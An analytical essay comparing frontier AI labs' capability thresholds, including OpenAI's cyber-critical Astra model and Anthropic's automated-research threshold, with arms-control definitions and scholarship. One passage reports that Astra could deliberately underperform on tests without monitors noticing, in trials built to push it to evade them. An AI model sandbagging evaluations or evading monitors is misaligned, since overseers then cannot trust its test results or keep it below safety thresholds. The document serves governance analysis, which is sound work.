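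In 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI slowed development and planned more testing and security before any release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a requirement of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold, and the company released it two days later.

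Part of the difficulty was that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

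The episode also shows how much room a threshold leaves for judgment. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest run for longer, but continued smaller-scale work. A strict reader might say this was not a halt, but OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that the safeguards existed by the time it did. OpenAI decided both when Astra had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. Still, the framework led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and restrict access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

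Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already decided to write sabotage risk reports for its later, stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

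Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one that depended partly on whether AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It clarified the wording in April and revised it again in July. Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

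The second comparison can change the result. Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was 3 units a year, and that without AI the rate would now have slowed to 1.5. With AI, it stays at 3. AI has doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because it is set at 6. The company reasons that if a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, the trend should continue and not accelerate. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement, but it means AI could be doing much of the research before this part of the threshold is met, and progress could jump if the slowdown ended.

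OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure the same danger against different baselines. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind asks whether progress has accelerated substantially from "historical rates", without specifying which years count.

Tests can also mislead if a model hides what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI designed those trials to push the model to evade the monitors, so they do not show that Astra hid anything in its real assessments. But the result makes a low score weaker evidence that a later model is below a threshold.

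OpenAI is now working on broader rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should document why a large training run is safe before they continue it, even if the model has not crossed a threshold. In November, the company also brought in METR and three other outside groups to examine its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). And it has proposed thresholds that all developers would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limits would change as human abilities grow and confidence in safety improves. This baseline would therefore also move, and the proposal does not specify the exact thresholds.

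### High lines and intended uses

When OpenAI published its Critical thresholds in April 2025, it wrote that none of its models met them. No existing system met the British definition of autonomous weapons either, but that definition gave no way to test for "higher-level intent". OpenAI's threshold described something a tester could observe, and a model met it within 17 months. A threshold that no existing system meets can still be a useful commitment, provided that someone can tell when a system reaches it and whoever set it doesn't move it first.

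Anthropic's threshold for automated research is somewhere in between. It describes observable events, but the company has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The revisions so far look like honest attempts to clarify what the company means, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish them from revisions meant to keep models below the threshold.

The main weakness of the American test for semi-autonomous weapons is that it depends on what a crew intends. Most capability thresholds avoid this weakness. Testers who switch off a model's refusals are trying to find out what anyone could do with it. This approach is closer to the Geneva chair's reading of "is capable of", under which a weapon's intended purpose does not matter.

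A few thresholds do depend on use. Google DeepMind's first level for research acceleration requires that the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so an equally able model that staff had not yet used for this would not reach it. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The access condition makes sense because a model without access has little to sabotage, but it also means that a model can cross the threshold without any change to its software if employees give it more access. Similarly, the unmodified Patriot system became more dangerous in 2003 when its surroundings changed.

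Intended use matters more once OpenAI chooses safeguards. It gave advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers, then planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. The Pentagon can exempt a gun because it is mounted on a ship and aimed at incoming missiles. But finding a flaw in a browser is the same work whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it, so OpenAI has to judge who is asking for access.

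### Where models stop resembling weapons

Anyone with a storage drive and access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy the model, whereas building a second Phalanx takes a factory. Changing a model also costs little compared with training it, and Google DeepMind warns that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. A threshold therefore has to account for versions that the original developer never made or tested.

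Whether a developer can recall a model depends on how it was released. If customers use the model over the internet, the company can add safeguards or switch it off within hours, which no arms exporter can do with a drone it has sold. Once the weights are public, nobody can get every copy back, whereas states can clear mines and destroy stockpiles, however slowly. Public weights also permanently affect any baseline that counts rivals' models, because the capability they add remains available. Even so, Google DeepMind allows for releasing the weights of a model at a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

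A model also has far more uses than a weapon. The cluster munitions negotiators could list five characteristics of a shell and be fairly sure they had described what it did. The same AI model may write software, tutor children and help plan an attack, so banning the model would mean giving up much more than banning the shell. A model's limits are also harder to verify than a weapon's physical characteristics. An inspector can weigh a submunition, but a tester can only show that a model did something, never that it can't. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. This difference in verification is one of degree, since nobody could have learned from a Patriot missile's dimensions that its software would mistake a British jet for a missile.

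Scholars who compare arms control with AI governance have mostly studied military AI, so their conclusions apply only indirectly to commercial models. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) drew on the history of nuclear weapons and was cautiously hopeful. He argued that shared norms can slow the spread of a technology even when states have strong reasons to want it, and that organised groups of experts can prompt governments to negotiate. He was less hopeful about safety, and considered promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate because complex, fast-moving systems produce accidents that their designers did not foresee.

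In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is so widespread and useful, but that states might agree to limit particular uses. They say success depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people find it, and on practical matters such as whether the rule is clear and whether states can check that others follow it. Compliance is hard to check for software, because two outwardly identical machines can run different programs.

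Maas, Scharre and Lamberth agree that some control is possible, but disagree mainly about what it depends on. Maas gives more weight to experts and norms, which can change what governments want. Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to military value and verification, which limit what governments will accept. One of Anthropic's commitments fits Scharre and Lamberth's account better. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it does. The outside assessors at OpenAI are a small step towards that kind of evidence, but they examine only one company, and a rival would have to trust their findings.

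Maas later collected dozens of analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023) and warned that policymakers who adopt one without examining it may choose rules that do not fit. The weapons analogy is most useful for drafting questions, such as what a rule compares a new system with and who decides whether the system qualifies for an exception. It is much less useful for estimating how dangerous a model is.
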